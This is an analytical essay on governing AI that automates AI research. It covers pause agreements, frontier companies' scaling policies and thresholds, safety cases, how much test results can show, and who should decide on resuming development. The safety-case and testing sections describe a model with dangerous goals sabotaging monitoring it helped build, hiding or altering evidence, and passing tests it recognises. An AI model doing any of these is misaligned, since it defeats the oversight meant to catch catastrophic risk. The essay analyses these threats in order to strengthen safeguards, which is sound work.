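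Finke's grades for a condition based on the absence of incidents look too generous. Existing AI might cause no serious harm for years even if the next generation would be dangerous, and someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause an incident on purpose. Finke raises both objections but still grades the condition's accuracy as medium. A single global project would at least end the race between companies, but it would need unprecedented cooperation. If the condition required a particular country to join, that country could keep the limit in force by staying out.

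Finke recommends a five-year agreement. In that time, members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. The members would then have to agree on those conditions. If they failed to, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as an outside country being about to catch up. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. If no outside country could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to leave early.

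The main weakness is that the halt ends by default unless the members agree to extend it. A country that wants to resume can end it by refusing both the proposed conditions and the extension, whether or not AI has become safer. Under the MIRI treaty, a refusal by the United States or China would instead keep the limits in place. Finke's default makes the agreement easier to sign and unlikely to become permanent, while MIRI's is safer if the danger remains. As a compromise, the cap could rise by one small step after a deadlock instead of being removed.

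### What the companies have promised

Finke suggests that companies turn their conditions for releasing models into conditions for resuming development. Their written frameworks are more specific about AI that automates AI research than any treaty is, but their promises to stop have weakened since 2023.

In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The promise applied regardless of what competitors did, and it was still in the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive told Time that it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update so far.

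Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to delay development as needed in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and this requirement lasts as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor at that capability level can make such an argument, in which case Anthropic must match their standard.

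Neither commitment applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is where the 2023 promise would have hurt Anthropic most. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its own judgment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he prefers an open retreat to a broken promise. Anthropic can fairly reply that a promise it would not keep gives outsiders false security. But the change also means nobody can rely on the written policy to stop the company.

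OpenAI originally said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that by April 2025 OpenAI might release even a model with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI did promise in its new framework not to deploy very capable models until it had built sufficient safeguards, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards.

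Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, allowed for a hold on development or deployment if a model neared a threshold before safeguards were ready. The company presents many of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole field, since they are less effective if only one developer adopts them. The table compares the three companies' thresholds for AI that does AI research.

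| Framework | Threshold | What the company promises at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Stronger security, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments and public risk reports |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | AI helps as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Stronger security |
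| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | AI works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI at a similar cost | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

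OpenAI's Critical threshold has the firmest consequence but could come very late. Its speed criterion requires AI to advance at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Four months at that pace would bring as much progress as 20 months at the 2024 pace. Anthropic's threshold comes earlier, because the pace only has to double and an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one, but crossing it does not stop anything.

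Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' worth of progress in one. If computation and better algorithms normally make AI training nine times as effective in a year, the threshold is a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year. Reaching it takes more than doubling each researcher's output, since twice the work does not usually produce twice the progress. In July Anthropic also clarified that the threshold is not met if AI only keeps progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. The clarification suits a threshold for runaway acceleration, but it means AI could take over a large share of the research without a doubling.

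Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both can be true, since the earlier judgment is about a single model and the later one is about where Anthropic's research is heading.

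The measurement is too rough to establish whether AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, it put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). One of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic had already admitted in February that ruling out that an earlier version of the threshold had been crossed required more subjective judgments than it would like.

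Anthropic still listed the July policy as current on 2 December. So by its own measure, the company is at or near the start of the final phase, and its written rules do not require it to stop.

### What a safety case would contain

Anthropic and Pachocki both want developers to justify their decisions with arguments about safety, not just test results. Anthropic moved in this direction in October 2024, when it replaced a fixed list of tests with a requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. It thought tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or be stricter than necessary.

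A safety case starts from a precise claim. A developer might claim that one model, used by the developer's own researchers in named data centres for the next six months, has less than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The developer then lists every way it can think of that the claim could be false and gives evidence against each.

For AI that automates AI research, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that:

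- no user or thief, even one backed by a leading state, can use the model to cause a catastrophe
- no employee, including the chief executive, can misuse it with the company's internal access
- the model has no dangerous goals, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own.

To make the argument about the model's own behaviour, a developer can show that the model is not capable of serious sabotage, that monitoring and restrictions would stop it if it tried, or that it has no inclination to try. Lack of ability is the easiest to demonstrate, and this argument works well for weak models. It fails in the final phase, when the model is by definition good at AI research and has access to the systems that train its successor. The developer then has to rely on the safeguards and on evidence about the model's character.

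Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has dangerous goals, a 10% chance that the monitoring misses an attempt at sabotage, and a 10% chance that the remaining restrictions fail. If these are independent, the chance that all three happen is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. But if the same model helped write the monitoring software and set up the restrictions, a model with dangerous goals could have made both fail. In the worst case, the chance that all three happen is 10%. A safety case therefore has to show that the safeguards are independent of the model and of each other.

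The evidence may also depend on the model. Anthropic expects AI will do much of the analysis behind risk assessments at this stage, and may be able to hide or alter evidence. It wants developers to examine that possibility under very high standards of proof. Developers could, for example, have people repeat a sample of the important experiments on computers the model cannot access.

Safeguards also have to keep working after the developer has described them. In August Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen users' requests and its models' answers. It then lowered its assessment of its protection against chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In a safety case, the developer should explain how it will notice such a failure and what it will shut down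 in response.

Recursive self-improvement adds a timing problem. A safety case for one model does not cover the successors that model builds. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models, and gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment. If AI systems produced a new generation every few weeks, reviewers would always be assessing an outdated one. The developer would have to slow down enough for reviews to keep up, or make a much more ambitious case that the whole process of building successors is safe.

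Anthropic's risk reports are the closest documents to such a case so far, and they show how hard it is to write a convincing one. The company's February report argued that there was very little risk from its models automating research. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A poorly supported conclusion can still be right, so this is not evidence that the models were dangerous. But a company that has to show its system is safe needs a stronger argument.

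### How much tests can settle

Most of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests. Bostrom uses a simple model of this evidence, in which a system with a probability *r* of causing a catastrophe also fails each test with probability *r*. The system therefore passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. The ratio of this probability at one level of risk to that at another shows how strongly the passes favour the first level over the second.

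Ten passes in a row favour a 10% risk over a 20% risk by

(0.9 / 0.8)^10 ≈ 3.2 to 1.

If the two seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected risk falls only from 15% to about 12%. Five passes favour a 10% risk over an 80% risk by

(0.9 / 0.2)^5 ≈ 1,845 to 1.

Tests can therefore expose a terrible system quickly, but they are poor at telling a fairly dangerous system from one half as dangerous. Bostrom says they distinguish "clearly terrible" systems from "not obviously terrible" ones.

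But the decision to go ahead may depend on the difference between 10% and 20%, or between 1% and 2%. If the risk is 1%, a system has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. So a developer that wanted strong evidence that the risk is below 1% would need about 300 passes in a row, in tests as revealing as Bostrom assumes.

Real tests are less revealing, partly because models can often recognise them. Suppose a model recognises half of its tests and always passes those. Its chance of passing a given test rises to 1 − *r*/2, and five passes then favour a 10% risk over an 80% risk by only about 10 to 1. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the ratio falls to 1.4 to 1. The same five passes that looked almost conclusive are then nearly worthless as evidence.

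Repeated tests can also all miss the same weakness. In one study that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. They often succeeded, but no tester did so in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people took less than five days to find methods that worked in all ten, which suggests that the first group's failure was due more to its methods than to the system.

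Tests may miss sudden jumps as well. Until 2024 Anthropic reassessed its models after every three months of improvements made after initial training. It then lengthened the interval to six months because frequent testing had left teams too little time to improve the tests. But at the recent pace, the length of tasks that AI can handle almost triples in six months, so an ability could appear and develop between two assessments. According to ai.rud.is, models also score too close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability for those tests to show further gains.

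Monitoring models while they work can catch some of what tests miss, but in October 2026 METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

Testing is still worthwhile. In Bostrom's full model, developers test the system each time safety work has cut its risk by another 20%, then launch early if it keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. He concludes that they should choose a rule for responding to evidence instead of a fixed date. The rule helps only if the people in charge let a failed test delay the launch. A developer could make that more likely by publishing, before each test, which result would make it stop.

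### Who decides

At present, companies largely judge themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. They know the system best and can act within hours, but they also lose the most from a delay.

If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must also approve it. This extra check is sensible because every company can make the same argument. Suppose five companies each create a 2% risk of catastrophe. Each can say that it adds little to the roughly 8% from the others, but if all five go ahead on that basis, the total risk is almost 10%.

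Outside auditors have less to gain from a favourable answer than developers do, but they have the smallest role in evaluating AI self-improvement. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it listed outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement, according to the forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. The post calls for independent bodies to decide whether a model has crossed the thresholds.

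The public can learn from an audit only what the auditors were shown and allowed to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based entirely on the company's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR saw far more for its later assessment of AI research at Anthropic, but the company removed most of the best evidence from the published version because it could have helped competitors.

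Anthropic's policy now requires review by independent reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but only when a risk report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves important information out of the public version. The trust can request a review in other cases, but Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. Reviewers receive a report only around the time it goes to the board, after the chief executive has approved it, so the company may have acted before they finish. They can publish their objections but cannot block a decision.

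A government can compare all the companies in its country and demand information they would not give an auditor. But officials may lack the expertise to judge a safety case, and a government that wants to win the race to AGI has a reason to accept a weak one. The risk also falls on people in other countries, who have no vote.

An international body could represent more of those people, though it would be slower and would need to handle secrets that rival states do not want to share. Finke would let such a body propose the conditions for relaxing a limit but leave the final decision to member states, partly because some will be more worried about AI than others. Members could then reject a bad proposal, though their disagreements could also block a good one.

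Some of the companies do not claim the final word. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide whether a developer's arguments are adequate, and Pachocki wants outsiders to enforce mandatory safety standards. In November Amodei wrote that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. The companies disagree more about how much power outsiders should have than about whether to involve them, and none has agreed to wait until an outside judge exists.

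Part of the dispute comes from treating two questions as one. Auditors are well placed to judge whether the evidence supports a company's estimate that the risk is 2%. Whether 2% is acceptable depends on how people value the benefits, their own safety and future generations, and auditors have no special authority on that. An elected government has a better claim to decide it for its own country, and an international agreement would be better still for a risk to everyone. A workable arrangement could therefore have auditors check the safety case and governments set the acceptable risk before any company has a finished system and a reason to argue for a higher limit.
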